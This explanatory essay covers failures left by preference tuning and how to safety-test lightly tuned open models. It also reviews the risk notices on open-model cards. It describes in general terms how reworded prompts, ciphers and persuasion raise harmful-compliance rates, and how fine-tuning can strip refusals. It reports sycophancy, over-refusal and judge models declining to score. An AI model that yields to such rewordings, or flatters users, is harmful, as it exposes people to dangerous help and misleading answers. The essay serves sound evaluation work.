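Preference tuning probably leaves dialect prejudice in place because the prejudice appears only when someone compares the answers to two different prompts, and a preference pair contains two answers to one prompt. A rater can mark an openly racist sentence as worse, but a rater who sees "cleaner" suggested for one speaker can't know that the model would have suggested "teacher" if the same person had written in standard English.

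Later work supports the general pattern but not every detail. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that aligned models looked unbiased in explicit tests but showed more implicit racial bias than their unaligned versions. In ambiguous contexts, the aligned models' early layers did not represent race, which may have kept their safeguards from taking effect. Bui and colleagues (2025) also found prejudice when they tested models on German dialects, but telling a model that a speaker used a dialect produced more bias than the dialect itself. Training against open prejudice may therefore cover only the groups developers had in mind.

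The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 is weak evidence about the effect of feedback training, because OpenAI also made other changes between the two models and outsiders can't inspect the intermediate stages. The tests also forced models to make judgements from a few lines of text, which a deployed assistant might decline to do. Repeating the dialect test on the SFT and DPO checkpoints of an open model would show more directly whether light preference tuning changes dialect prejudice.

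### Left in place or made worse

False statements and dialect prejudice are mainly failures that preference tuning leaves in place. Both can start in pretraining, and ordinary preference pairs don't contain the information needed to correct them. Training on pairs ranked by factual accuracy can reduce false statements, but a judge who rewards confident guesses can increase them.

Poor calibration and excess length are failures that preference tuning can make worse. Their causes are in the method and the judging.

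Sycophancy comes partly from earlier training and partly from preference tuning. Base models already defer to claims in a prompt, and much of the tendency to give in during a conversation appears during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The preference stage's contribution depends largely on which models wrote the answers in its preference pairs.

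## How should a lightly tuned model be tested?

A useful test starts from a claim that its results could disprove, and "this model is safe" is too vague. A small team might instead claim that one version of its model, with no system prompt (a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message), gives harmful help on fewer than 3% of plain harmful requests in English. It might add that the model refuses fewer than 10% of harmless requests and became no less safe during preference tuning. The team needs enough prompts to estimate both rates well, and to support the claim about tuning it has to give the same prompts to checkpoints from before and after. None of these claims covers a determined attacker, who needs only one wording that works.

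### Which checkpoints to compare

The team should test the base model, the SFT checkpoint and the preference-tuned checkpoint. Comparing the SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints shows what preference tuning changed, and testing the base model shows which failures were there from the start. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran the same harmful prompts on twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. The SFT version of the chat model gave the fewest unsafe answers, so a tester with only the base and final versions would have seen an improvement and missed the decline in safety after SFT.

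Comparisons with the base model are less precise. A base model has not learned a chat format, so Latif and colleagues gave it plain text to continue and used chat formatting for the later checkpoints. Part of any difference between the base model and the SFT checkpoint may come from this change in format. A team that tunes another company's released model can use that release as its "before" checkpoint.

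### Choosing the prompts

A test needs harmful prompts, suspicious-looking harmless prompts to measure over-refusal, and factual questions to show whether the model makes things up.

Two sets of harmful prompts are widely used. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built *SORRY-Bench* as a balanced set after finding that ten earlier collections covered topics unevenly, with about a third as many prompts on self-harm as on fraud. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe *AILuminate*, a much larger benchmark from MLCommons, an industry association. For harmless prompts, testers can use XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023), and for factual questions, they can use OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024).

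| Test set | Contents | Main gaps | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 440 harmful prompts, 10 on each of 44 topics, plus 20 rewordings of each | Only ten prompts per topic; no harmless prompts | A March 2025 release dropped a topic on impersonation |
| AILuminate 1.0 | 24,000 prompts on 12 hazards, half of them secret | Single-turn and English only at release; no expert attackers | Replaced MLCommons' version 0.5 |
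| XSTest | 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful ones | Small, public and in English | OR-Bench (2024) has about 80,000 harmless prompts |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 short factual questions | No long answers or reasoning | SimpleQA Verified (2025) has 1,000 checked questions |

SORRY-Bench measures whether a model fulfils a request, and fulfilling a request isn't always harmful. Its topics include legal advice, which most models give. A developer who allows legal advice should exclude that topic from the unsafe rate, and should decide to do so before seeing the results.

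Reworded prompts matter more than the original prompts when testing a lightly tuned model. The rewordings include slang, misspellings, translations, ciphers and persuasion, such as lying about who is asking. Latif and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fulfilled 13.1% of the original prompts, but 91.5% when they were reworded in the most effective style. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate rose from 23.2% to 58.5%. The higher figures are the worst results across 20 styles, so they are a better measure of what an attacker could get than of ordinary use.

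AILuminate keeps half of its prompts secret to make it harder for developers to train on the test. The other half is for practice. MLCommons has published 1,200 of these 12,000 practice prompts and supplies the rest on request. The prompts imitate naive users, who ask directly, and users who know a little about safety training and might claim to be safety researchers.

Ghosh and colleagues assign the official grade by comparing a model's share of violating answers with a reference rate. The reference is the higher rate of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A model with at most half the reference rate gets "Very Good", and one with at least three times the reference rate gets "Poor". A model's grade can therefore fall when the reference rate drops, even if the model hasn't changed. Only "Excellent" has an absolute threshold, at most 0.1% violating answers.

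Under the AILuminate rules, medical, legal, financial and electoral advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, regardless of whether it is accurate. If the correct dose is eight tablets, the answer "twelve tablets, but ask a pharmacist" would pass, while "eight tablets" with no disclaimer could fail. A developer therefore can't use the health score as evidence that a model's medical answers are correct.

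Scoring only accuracy rewards guessing, so a factual test should count abstentions separately from wrong answers, as SimpleQA does. The team should also turn off web search, or the test will measure the search tool as well as the model.

A test is saturated when the models of interest all score too close to perfect for it to separate them. The original SORRY-Bench prompts are nearly saturated for the three commercial models that Latif and colleagues tested (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5). Their unsafe rates ranged from 3.4% to 5.5%, a difference of nine answers out of 440. The six small open models had unsafe rates from 5.7% to 58.2%, so the test still separates lightly tuned models well.

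Fixing a benchmark's known faults doesn't make it complete. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on the faults MLCommons had found in version 0.5 of its benchmark, and that many more emerged over the following months.

A model's training data may also include public test prompts. Menezes and colleagues checked for this by searching their training and test text for identical runs of 13 words. They found overlaps in 73 of 15,026 test items, none of them in the safety or over-refusal sets. This method does not detect paraphrases.

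### Fixing the format and the sampling

A chat template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the answer should begin. A test that uses the wrong template may measure the model's confusion about the format instead of its usual behavior. On intermediate checkpoints of the Portuguese model Manacá, Menezes and colleagues compared the format used in training with three formats made for other models. The average probability the model gave to its own tokens fell from 0.656 to 0.347. In one of the unfamiliar formats, it answered a question about photosynthesis by describing a photograph. The published model has no chat template set in its software, so a tester who relies on the default gets the wrong format.

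If the prompt is harmful, a judge will probably label such nonsense safe. But the wrong format can also make a model look less safe. When Xie and colleagues left out the template's special markers, the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 and Gemma fulfilled rose by 7 to 30 percentage points, while Llama-3's share hardly changed.

A system prompt can hide the fact that training has not made a model safer. Latif and colleagues compared three ways of training the reasoning model VibeThinker-3B for safety, all using a system prompt with instructions to refuse harmful requests. The model trained with one common reinforcement learning method got the highest reward during training. When tested without the system prompt, it gave unsafe responses 15.2% of the time, compared with 15.4% before the training. The test also used different prompts and sampling settings, so the missing system prompt may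 not be the whole explanation. People who download open weights can leave out any system prompt, so testers should run the main test without one. They can then measure how much the recommended prompt helps in a second run.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. For the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Instruct, unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% at temperatures up to 1.0, then reached 8.3% at 1.3. At 1.6, SORRY-Bench's own judge scored no responses as fulfilling the request because the output had broken down, so a tester who saw only that score might think the model was perfectly safe.

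Testers should also check whether the limit on answer length cuts answers off. Menezes and colleagues found that a limit of 512 tokens cut off up to 32% of one model's answers, so they regenerated every model's answers with a limit of 1,024. At temperature zero, VibeThinker-3B often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, and it gave a final answer to only 765 of 1,200 AILuminate prompts. 140 of those answers (18.3%) were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would misleadingly lower the rate to 11.7%.

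Missing answers distort results for commercial models too. GPT-5.5 returned nothing, or its provider blocked the request, on 17.6% of the AILuminate prompts. Latif and colleagues counted all of these as safe, which gave an unsafe rate of 2.5%, compared with 3.0% among the answers the judge evaluated. A report should therefore give the number of prompts, answers and labels for each model.

### Labelling the answers

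Testers should label each answer by its content. Xie and colleagues count an answer as fulfilment if it provides substantial content that directly helps with the harmful request, even if it opens with an apology. An answer that begins "Sure, here it is" but gives nothing useful counts as a refusal.

Six of the researchers labelled 7,040 answers by this rule, so judge models could be scored against the human labels. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100.

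| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained on some of the human labels | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o, with written instructions | 78.9 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 60.6 |
| Mistral 7B, with written instructions | 53.9 |
| Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier | 39.0 |
| A program that looks for refusal phrases | 37.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, told to reason before judging | −50.8 |

Llama-3-8B scored below zero because it often refused to judge, which Xie and colleagues counted as disagreement. The trained Mistral judge had an advantage because its training examples were other answers to the same prompts. The safety classifiers were at a disadvantage because their developers had built them around different definitions of unsafe text.

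Even a kappa of 81 leaves many errors. People labelled about 30% of the answers as fulfilment. A judge that gave the same share of positive labels at random would agree with them on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of answers. A kappa of 81 means that the judge's agreement is 81% of the way from 58% to 100%, or about 92%. The judge therefore disagrees with people on about 8% of answers, which is higher than the unsafe rate of many tuned models.

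Newer judges also disagree about how often models are unsafe. Latif and colleagues had three judge models label the same responses. A Claude Haiku model marked about 23% as unsafe, a GPT model 16% and a Claude Opus model 11%. Each judge nearly always gave the same label when it saw a response again, so these differences come mostly from the judges' different thresholds for calling a response unsafe. In 134 of the 246 disagreements the researchers examined, Haiku alone marked the response as unsafe. These responses were often borderline explanations or long discussions of a harmful topic.

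The three judges ranked checkpoints in nearly the same order overall, with reported rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. But each judge ranked the three checkpoints with published rates in a different order. Haiku rated one of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning variants the least safe of the three at 67%, while the GPT model rated it the safest at 31%. A developer can rely on one judge to spot large differences between checkpoints, but not to rank similar ones.

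Judges' ratings also depend on things other than harm. Menezes and colleagues cite Eiras and colleagues, who found that changes to an answer's style misled safety judges, and Pasch, who found that judge models rate refusals on ethical grounds more favourably than people do. They also cite an experiment by Zhang in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged answers to 400 harmful requests. Changing the judge's instructions moved the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points. A test report should therefore include the judge's exact instructions, name and version.

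A judge may refuse to label an answer. Manacá's judge refused to score two of six safety items, whatever the answer was. In a comparison by Latif and colleagues, a newer Opus model sometimes declined to score answers about chemical or biological weapons. Latif and colleagues left those answers out and don't say how many there were. The missing labels are unlikely to be random, because a judge is most likely to decline on the most dangerous topics. People should label the answers that a judge won't score.

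If people also label a random sample of the remaining answers, the team can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. Suppose the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers, wrongly flags 3% of safe ones, and flags 5% of all answers. If t is the true unsafe rate, then

0.05 = 0.90 × t + 0.03 × (1 − t),

so t = (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.023, or about 2.3%. Of 1,000 answers, about 23 would be unsafe, and the judge would catch 21 of them. It would also flag 29 of the 977 safe answers, so most of its flags would be false alarms.

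The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the false alarm rate. If the 3% comes from 6 flags among 200 safe answers, the actual rate could easily be anywhere from 1.4% to 6.4%. The corrected unsafe rate would then range from zero to about 4.1%. The team should also estimate the judge's errors separately for each checkpoint, because preference tuning changes how answers are written and the new style may affect those errors.

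### How certain is a rate?

The range of 1.4% to 6.4% is a Wilson interval, a standard way to express how uncertain a rate is. With n answers and an observed unsafe rate of p, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96. If a model gives six unsafe answers to 200 prompts, p is 0.03. The middle of the interval is then 0.039 and the margin on each side is 0.025, which gives about 1.4% to 6.4%.

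If none of the 200 answers is unsafe, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/203.84, so the true unsafe rate could still be about 1.9%. With 200 prompts, a team can support a claim that the unsafe rate is below 3% only if at most one answer is unsafe. To support a rate of 0.1%, AILuminate's threshold for "Excellent", it would need about 3,800 prompts with no unsafe answers. Ten safe answers out of ten on one SORRY-Bench topic are compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 28% on that topic.

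Menezes and colleagues enlarged their tests because small ones give imprecise results. With the original 16 harmful prompts, a model that refuses 15 has a confidence interval of about 72% to 99% for its refusal rate, and one that refuses 12 has an interval of about 51% to 90%. These intervals overlap too much to say with any confidence which model is safer.

A Wilson interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter, but researchers wrote or selected them. It also assumes that every label is correct.

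Testing one answer per prompt can miss rare failures. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time, someone who asks 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one, assuming the tries are independent.

A model with an average failure rate of 1% could have a 1% chance of failing on every prompt, or it could fail every time on one prompt in 100 and never on the others. In the second case, repeating a request makes no difference. To tell these cases apart, the team has to sample several answers to each prompt and report how the failures are spread across prompts.

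Extra answers are not a substitute for extra prompts. If pᵢ is the chance of an unsafe answer to prompt i, and the team samples K answers to each prompt, the variance of a prompt's average is

variance of pᵢ between prompts + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/K.

A larger K shrinks only the second part. If 10% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, eight answers per prompt give no more information than one.

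Random variation in a model's answers can reverse a test result. Latif and colleagues tested the same trained versions of VibeThinker-3B twice at temperature zero, with the same 200 prompts and recorded settings. The version trained with the common reinforcement learning method gave unsafe responses 3 percentage points more often than the original in one run and 5.5 points less often in the other. At most one answer in 100 was identical between the runs, probably because tiny rounding differences changed a token partway through. Inconsistent judging did not cause the reversal, since the judge graded the saved answers five times and all five labels agreed in 98.7% of cases. With eight answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, the two versions' unsafe response rates differed by only 0.2 points.

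### Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts

When two checkpoints answer the same prompts, many of the prompts that are hard for one are also hard for the other, and a paired test accounts for this. Suppose the SFT checkpoint gives 6 unsafe answers to 200 prompts and the preference-tuned checkpoint gives 16. Their Wilson intervals overlap (1.4% to 6.4% and 5.0% to 12.6%), but the overlap doesn't show whether the rates differ.

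McNemar's test ignores the prompts on which both checkpoints are safe or both are unsafe. Suppose four prompts draw unsafe answers from both, two only from the SFT checkpoint and 12 only from the preference-tuned one. If tuning made no difference, each of the 14 remaining prompts would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 2 to 12 is

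2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 0.013.

The brackets contain the numbers of ways to get zero, one or two heads in 14 tosses, and the factor of two accounts for uneven splits in either direction. A chance of 1.3% is good evidence that the tuned checkpoint is less safe. If the two checkpoints had failed on entirely different prompts, the split would be 6 to 16 and the chance 5.2%, so the same totals would be weaker evidence.

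Two models can also have the same refusal rate but refuse different prompts. Menezes and colleagues found that Manacá and a rival model, Tucano2-qwen, each refused 17 of 184 harmless prompts, but no prompt was refused by both. Replacing one model with the other would therefore swap 17 needless refusals for 17 different ones.

If there are several answers per prompt, the team can use a bootstrap instead. The team draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers from both checkpoints for each prompt. It then recalculates the difference in unsafe rates, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of those differences.

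A bootstrap interval and McNemar's test can disagree when a result is close to the significance threshold. Latif and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's unsafe rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with its reasoning mode on than with it off. The bootstrap interval, 0.06 to 3.44 points, just excluded zero, but McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.0535, just above the usual 0.05 limit. It makes more sense to report a small, uncertain increase than to pick whichever method gives the preferred answer.

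Running many comparisons produces some false alarms by chance. The Holm-Bonferroni method reduces them by sorting the p-values and applying the strictest limit to the smallest. Menezes and colleagues compared Manacá's over-refusal with that of four other models and got p-values of 0.0021, 0.188, 0.230 and 1.000. The smallest is below its limit of 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The next is above its limit of 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017, so the method stops there and only the first difference counts as established.

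### Do safety scores just track capability?

Careful statistics don't ensure that a benchmark measures safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined each model's scores on ordinary benchmarks into one measure of general capability, then compared it with scores on safety benchmarks across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present the resulting rise in safety scores as progress in safety.

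The argument is strongest for tests of knowledge. A model that has learned more facts makes fewer false statements about them, whether or not anyone trained it to be honest. A more capable model may also be better at recognising harmful requests that are worded unclearly.

A correlation between safety and capability scores across models does not prove that the safety test measures only capability. Companies that can afford more pretraining can usually afford more safety training too, so both scores may rise for separate reasons. Greater capability can also make a model safer to use. A model that gives the right drug dose because it is better at arithmetic is safer for its users, even though safety training did not cause the improvement.

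Later evidence suggests that refusal tests measure something beyond capability. In tests by Latif and colleagues with reasoning off, larger Qwen3 models were mostly safer, with the rate of unsafe answers falling from 47.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 18.3% at 8 billion. But turning on reasoning, which usually helps with hard problems, raised the measured unsafe rate at all four sizes, although the increase at 8 billion could be due to chance. In a study by Wang and colleagues, the choice of preference data also greatly changed how often attacks succeeded but hardly affected general benchmark scores.

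Some tests give models better safety scores for being less capable. When Xie and colleagues encoded harmful requests in four ciphers, most models fulfilled fewer requests because they couldn't read or carry them out, and their nonsensical answers counted as refusals. GPT-4o's fulfillment rate rose by 12 to 16 percentage points with two of the ciphers, possibly because it could understand them. A weaker model can therefore look safer on these prompts and become more dangerous as its abilities improve, even if it is no more willing to help.

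A team can better separate safety from capability by comparing checkpoints built on the same base model and publishing capability scores next to the safety scores. When it tests requests in ciphers or rare languages, it should also check that the model can answer harmless requests written the same way. Otherwise, the model may fulfil few harmful requests because it can't handle the cipher or language, rather than because it refuses.

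### Modified versions need their own tests

A test result applies only to the weights and conditions that were tested. VibeThinker-3B is a version of Qwen2.5-3B that was trained further for reasoning. Latif and colleagues tested both models on 200 harmful prompts, with eight answers to each, and judged 10.5% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers unsafe and 15.4% of VibeThinker-3B's. Anyone who relied on the original model's score would have underestimated how often the modified one answered unsafely. Other changes can do far more damage, as fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples did to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

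Compressing a model also creates a new version of it. Many people run models with their weights rounded to four bits so that they fit on a smaller graphics card. Latif and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models in this form and caution that the uncompressed models may behave differently. A test report should therefore name the exact file, its numerical precision, the template, the system prompt and the sampling settings.

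Before release, a developer can fine-tune copies of the model on small sets of harmless and harmful examples and repeat the tests. This gives a rough idea of how easily fine-tuning undoes the safety training. It can't cover every possible change, so anyone who publishes a modified version needs to test it again.

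## What do developers say about these models at release?

Most people who download an open model will never test it themselves. They rely on the model card, which is the page they see before downloading the files from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Readers need to know how the developer trained the model, what the developer tested, which failures it found and what users should do about them. The cards that Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Ai2 and Arcee AI published between 2023 and 2026 cover these points very unevenly.

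### Mistral 7B Instruct

Mistral AI, a French start-up, released its first language model in 2023 by posting a magnet link on Twitter without explanation. A magnet link lets people download a file from each other's computers. The 404 Media news report *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* pointed out that week that nobody can withdraw or alter such a file while at least one person keeps sharing it.

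Paul Röttger, the safety researcher behind the XSTest benchmark, soon published 178 prompts with the model's answers, and 404 Media ran its own tests. The model gave seven steps for attacking a woman in the street and detailed arguments for ethnic cleansing in the Yugoslav wars. But it refused to explain how to beat one's wife, suggesting a therapist instead, and it argued against keeping Jewish people out of universities. A user couldn't predict which harmful requests it would refuse.

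Röttger mainly objected to the lack of information. He told 404 Media that Mistral had either run no safety evaluations or decided not to publish them, and that a company wanting to share an unmoderated model should say so explicitly from the start.

Mistral added a notice to its release page at some point after Röttger posted the answers, according to 404 Media, which compared the page with an archived version. In it, the company describes Mistral 7B Instruct as a "quick demonstration" that the base model is easy to fine-tune, and says that the model has no moderation mechanism. Mistral added the same clarification on Hugging Face, also after the release. The timing suggests that the company was reacting to Röttger, but it didn't immediately answer reporters' questions, so its reasons are unknown.

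It is also unclear whether the notice covers the model that gave those answers. The notice is about the Instruct version, but 404 Media attributes the answers to Mistral-7B-v0.1, the name of the base model. Base models don't usually refer people to a therapist, so some of the answers may have come from Instruct.

The phrase "moderation mechanism" is also ambiguous. It could mean a separate program that screens a model's answers, or refusals that the model learned in training. The first reading fits the facts better, since the model did refuse some requests. A user who took the second reading would expect no refusals at all. Under either reading, the user can't tell how often the model gives harmful help.

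Mistral AI's *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v01*, the model's card in Microsoft's Azure catalogue, still contained the notice in December 2025. The card mentions training on "a variety of publicly available conversation datasets" but doesn't name them, and it gives no test results. Its only guidance on use is that Mistral AI hopes to work with the community on guardrails so that people can deploy the model where outputs need moderation, which implies that they shouldn't do so yet.

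Mistral argued for open release on the grounds that public institutions and companies can audit open models for flaws. Röttger's list supports this argument, because he was an outsider and found serious failures within days of the release. But his findings reached only people who follow such news, and Mistral could no longer attach a warning to copies downloaded through the magnet link.

### Zephyr-7B-β

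Hugging Face was more open than most developers about giving up some safety to make a model more helpful. It reports on Zephyr's model card that removing built-in alignment from the training data raised the model's MT-Bench chat score but also left it prone to producing problematic text.

But the card doesn't show how much the removal affected performance or safety. It lists MT-Bench scores of 6.88 for the earlier Zephyr-7B-α and 7.34 for Zephyr-7B-β, without attributing any of the difference to the removal. It includes no safety benchmark, so a reader can't tell whether problematic answers became slightly more common or several times more common.

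The risks section of Zephyr's model card exists in at least two versions. In one, Hugging Face states that Zephyr "has not been aligned to human preferences for safety within the RLHF phase". The other says the model "has not been aligned to human preferences with techniques like RLHF". It appears in mlabonne's copy of the card, in *zephyr-7b-beta-5.0bpw-exl2*, a version of the model with weights compressed to about five bits each. Neither page shows when the wording changed or which version came first.

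The wording in the compressed version's card could mislead a reader into thinking that Zephyr had no preference tuning, although the card's first paragraph says that the developers used DPO. The wording is defensible only in the narrow sense that the preferences weren't human, since GPT-4 ranked the answers. The wording that mentions safety is more useful because it identifies safety as what the preference stage left out. It is still slightly inaccurate, since Zephyr had a DPO stage and no RLHF phase in the strict sense.

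Both versions add that Zephyr has no filtering of its responses "in the loop" like ChatGPT's. A developer can train a model to refuse or put a filter between the model and the user, two safeguards that Mistral's notice does not distinguish. Zephyr had neither, but someone who builds a product on it can add a filter without retraining the model.

Hugging Face also says it doesn't know the size or composition of the text that Mistral used to train the base model. This information matters more than it seemed to in 2023, because later experiments showed that the text used at the end of a base model's training can affect how well its refusals persist through DPO.

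Hugging Face advises people to use Zephyr only for education and research, but this advice isn't binding, because the model's MIT licence allows commercial use. In the model card, Hugging Face warns that Zephyr is behind commercial models in coding and maths, but doesn't mention that the model may make false statements.

mlabonne's card for the compressed version repeats the original model's MT-Bench score and DPO results but gives none for the compressed weights. This can also mislead readers, though the compression may have changed very little.

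### From OLMo to Olmo 3

Of these cards, the one for OLMo-7B-SFT, an early chat model from Ai2, has the most informative risk notice. In *Update README.md*, the edit that added the notice, natolambert described the model as a research artifact and not a consumer product. According to the notice, the model has no specific safety filter or safety training data because Ai2 meant it for people who study language model safety or build safety tools, and they need a model without those protections.

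The notice also claims that OLMo scores well relative to its peers on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic statements about minority groups, but warns that some prompts can still produce harmful content. A good ToxiGen result is relevant to insults and stereotypes but is weak evidence of whether the model would help somebody make a weapon, so treating it as a general safety result would be too optimistic.

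In the notice, natolambert advised developers to add safeguards against bias, privacy violations and other harms, and users to confirm factual claims before relying on them. The notice ends by making all users responsible for how they use the model. This advice is still general, but it follows from the model's lack of safety data. A developer who knows about that lack also knows that the safeguards must come from somewhere else.

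The notice for Olmo 3 is less specific, even though Ai2 had done much more safety work by then. *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct*, the card for a chat model, warns that Olmo 3, like any other model "without safety filtering", "can easily be prompted" to produce harmful or sensitive material. It adds that the model may also produce such material unintentionally, and it advises users to consider the risks and verify facts because many statements are inaccurate. *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B*, which describes a base model, contains identical text.

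The base and Instruct models carry the same warning, so someone choosing between them can't use it to compare their safety. In the 7B family, Latif and colleagues found that the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench prompts and the final Instruct model to 3.9%, a tenfold difference. The gap was less than fourfold on AILuminate.

"Without safety filtering" is ambiguous in the same way as Mistral's "moderation mechanism". It could mean that no separate program screens the answers, which is true of any model that people download as bare weights. It could also mean that nobody trained the model to refuse, but this is wrong for Olmo 3 Instruct. Ettinger and colleagues list about 5% of the 7B model's SFT prompts and 10% of its DPO prompts under safety.

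The 32B card doesn't mention that safety training, and describes the SFT and DPO data as maths, code, chat and general knowledge. The dataset names in those descriptions belong to a 7B reasoning model, so Ai2 may have copied the text from another card. When Ettinger and colleagues introduce the post-training data for the reasoning models in the technical report, they list maths, coding, instruction following and general conversation as abilities, but not safety. Unlike the 32B card, the notice for OLMo-7B-SFT mentions safety data, telling users that the model had none.

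The wording about facts also seems to have reverted to an earlier version. The edit to the OLMo-7B-SFT card deleted a line that said many facts from "OLMo or any LLM" will often be untrue and that users should check them, but the Olmo 3 notice contains almost the same line. Ai2 may have built the newer cards from an older template and lost the improved version.

The table of benchmark results in the 32B card is better evidence than the card's warning. One row, labelled only "Safety", gives 92.1 after SFT, 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 for the final model. The final score is higher than those of the seven other models in the table, which range from 68.8 for Gemma 3 27B to 85.8 for a Qwen 3 model. This is hard to reconcile with the warning, which compares Olmo 3 to any model without safety filtering.

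The table also shows that the score fell after SFT, which the text doesn't mention. The card doesn't define the score. If it is the percentage of acceptable answers, unacceptable ones rose from 7.9% to 10.5%, or by about a third. If it combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, the fall could mean that the model helped with more harmful requests, refused more harmless ones, or both. The technical report describes the safety evaluations in an appendix, which few people are likely to read before they download a model.

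The card's warning about inaccurate statements, "Facts should be verified", could also be more precise and much stronger with a figure from the same table. The final model scored 25.0 on PopQA, the set of short factual questions, so it answered about one in four correctly.

Ai2 could publish the model's unsafe rate on ordinary requests next to its generic warning about attackers, since most users aren't attackers and would benefit from knowing it. The generic notice is still reasonable. A determined attacker can get harmful answers from most open models, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. In that sense, "can easily be prompted" is true of both the base and Instruct models. A low unsafe rate on a model card might also encourage someone to deploy the model without a filter.

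### Trinity

Arcee AI's clearest safety statement is on the cards of its base models. *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* describes a checkpoint taken 10 trillion tokens into pretraining, before any instruction tuning. Its list of known limitations begins with "Not aligned for safety, helpfulness, or conversational tone" and also warns of raw or unstable behaviour. Arcee AI recommends the checkpoint for research and further fine-tuning, and says it released this version so that people can study what a large model learns from pretraining alone.

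The limitations on the finished base model's card seem to come from the card for the earlier checkpoint, TrueBase. CollectionStudio's *Trinity-Large-Base*, a copy on another Hugging Face account, lists the same four limitations word for word. One is that the model had no tuning on texts longer than its 8K pretraining window. This is true of TrueBase, but Arcee later extended the context, and the same page lists the finished model's context length as 512k.

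The page also lists the finished base model's instruction data as "None", but Sirovatka and colleagues report that the text used to extend its context included instruction-style data such as FLAN, a public collection of tasks phrased as instructions. Arcee may have meant only that the model had no separate instruction-tuning stage. The difference is important to anyone studying what a model can do before it sees any instructions. The safety warning is still correct because the finished base model had no post-training, but these errors suggest that nobody checked the whole list against the new checkpoint.

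In July 2026, Arcee AI's page for the chat model, *Trinity-Large-Preview*, had sections on architecture, benchmarks, training, usage and licence, but nothing on risks or limitations. CollectionStudio's copy of the page, from September 2026, had nothing on them either, though it doesn't show whether Arcee has since changed its own page. The technical report by Sirovatka and colleagues has no safety results.

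The base card includes a warning that the model isn't aligned for safety, and the Preview card doesn't. The missing warning doesn't establish that post-training solved the problem, though it may have. Arcee may also have tested the Preview without publishing the results, or may never have run a safety test. The documents don't show which, so the safest assumption for a user is that nobody has tested the model.

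The Preview is also the version most people are likely to chat with. Arcee AI calls it "chat-ready", claims frontier-level performance, and links to a website where anyone can try it. The page gives no explicit warning beyond describing the model as "lightly post-trained". A specialist may take that phrase as a sign that the model needs more testing, but a newcomer has no reason to connect it with safety.

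The card also omits SimpleQA, the benchmark of factual questions that bears most directly on false statements. Sirovatka and colleagues report a SimpleQA score of 23.92 for the Preview, but the card includes only the other four benchmarks from their report. Arcee may have left SimpleQA out because the card compares the Preview with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and it had no SimpleQA score for that model. The card therefore doesn't show that the Preview failed to answer about 76% of the questions correctly. Even the technical report doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

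Arcee AI gives a precise warning in its later card for Trinity-Large-Thinking, one that developers can test quickly. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer, and developers have to send that reasoning back to it on the next turn. Arcee AI explains that if they leave it out, simple tasks may still work, but on complex tasks the model can produce malformed tool calls, for instance by putting the call inside its reasoning. It also specifies which field to preserve.

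The September 2026 version of that card has no equivalent for safety, although Arcee AI promotes the model for agents that sort email, write code and schedule meetings. In its sample code, a customer-service agent looks up a customer by email address and cancels her subscription without checking who is asking. The code is only meant to demonstrate the message format, but a developer who reuses it gets detailed help with formatting and no advice about when an agent should ask for confirmation.

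Sirovatka and colleagues argue that organisations need models they can audit and host in their own environments, partly for regulatory reasons. Open weights make an audit possible, but if the developer hasn't published a safety test, the first one is up to the customer.

### Turning a warning into a claim

The table compares the chat models on the points that a user would want to know. For OLMo-7B-SFT it covers only the risk notice.

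| Model | Safety training described | Safety results given | Failures described | Advice to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | None; no moderation mechanism | None | None | Only implied |
| Zephyr-7B-β | Built-in alignment removed; no safety stage | None | Problematic text on request; weaker coding and maths | Research and education only |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | No safety filter or safety data | Good on ToxiGen relative to peers | Harmful content; plausible false statements | Add safeguards; confirm facts |
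| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | None mentioned | One undefined "Safety" score | Harmful content; inaccurate statements | Consider the risks; verify facts |
| Trinity-Large-Preview | None mentioned | None | None | None on safety |

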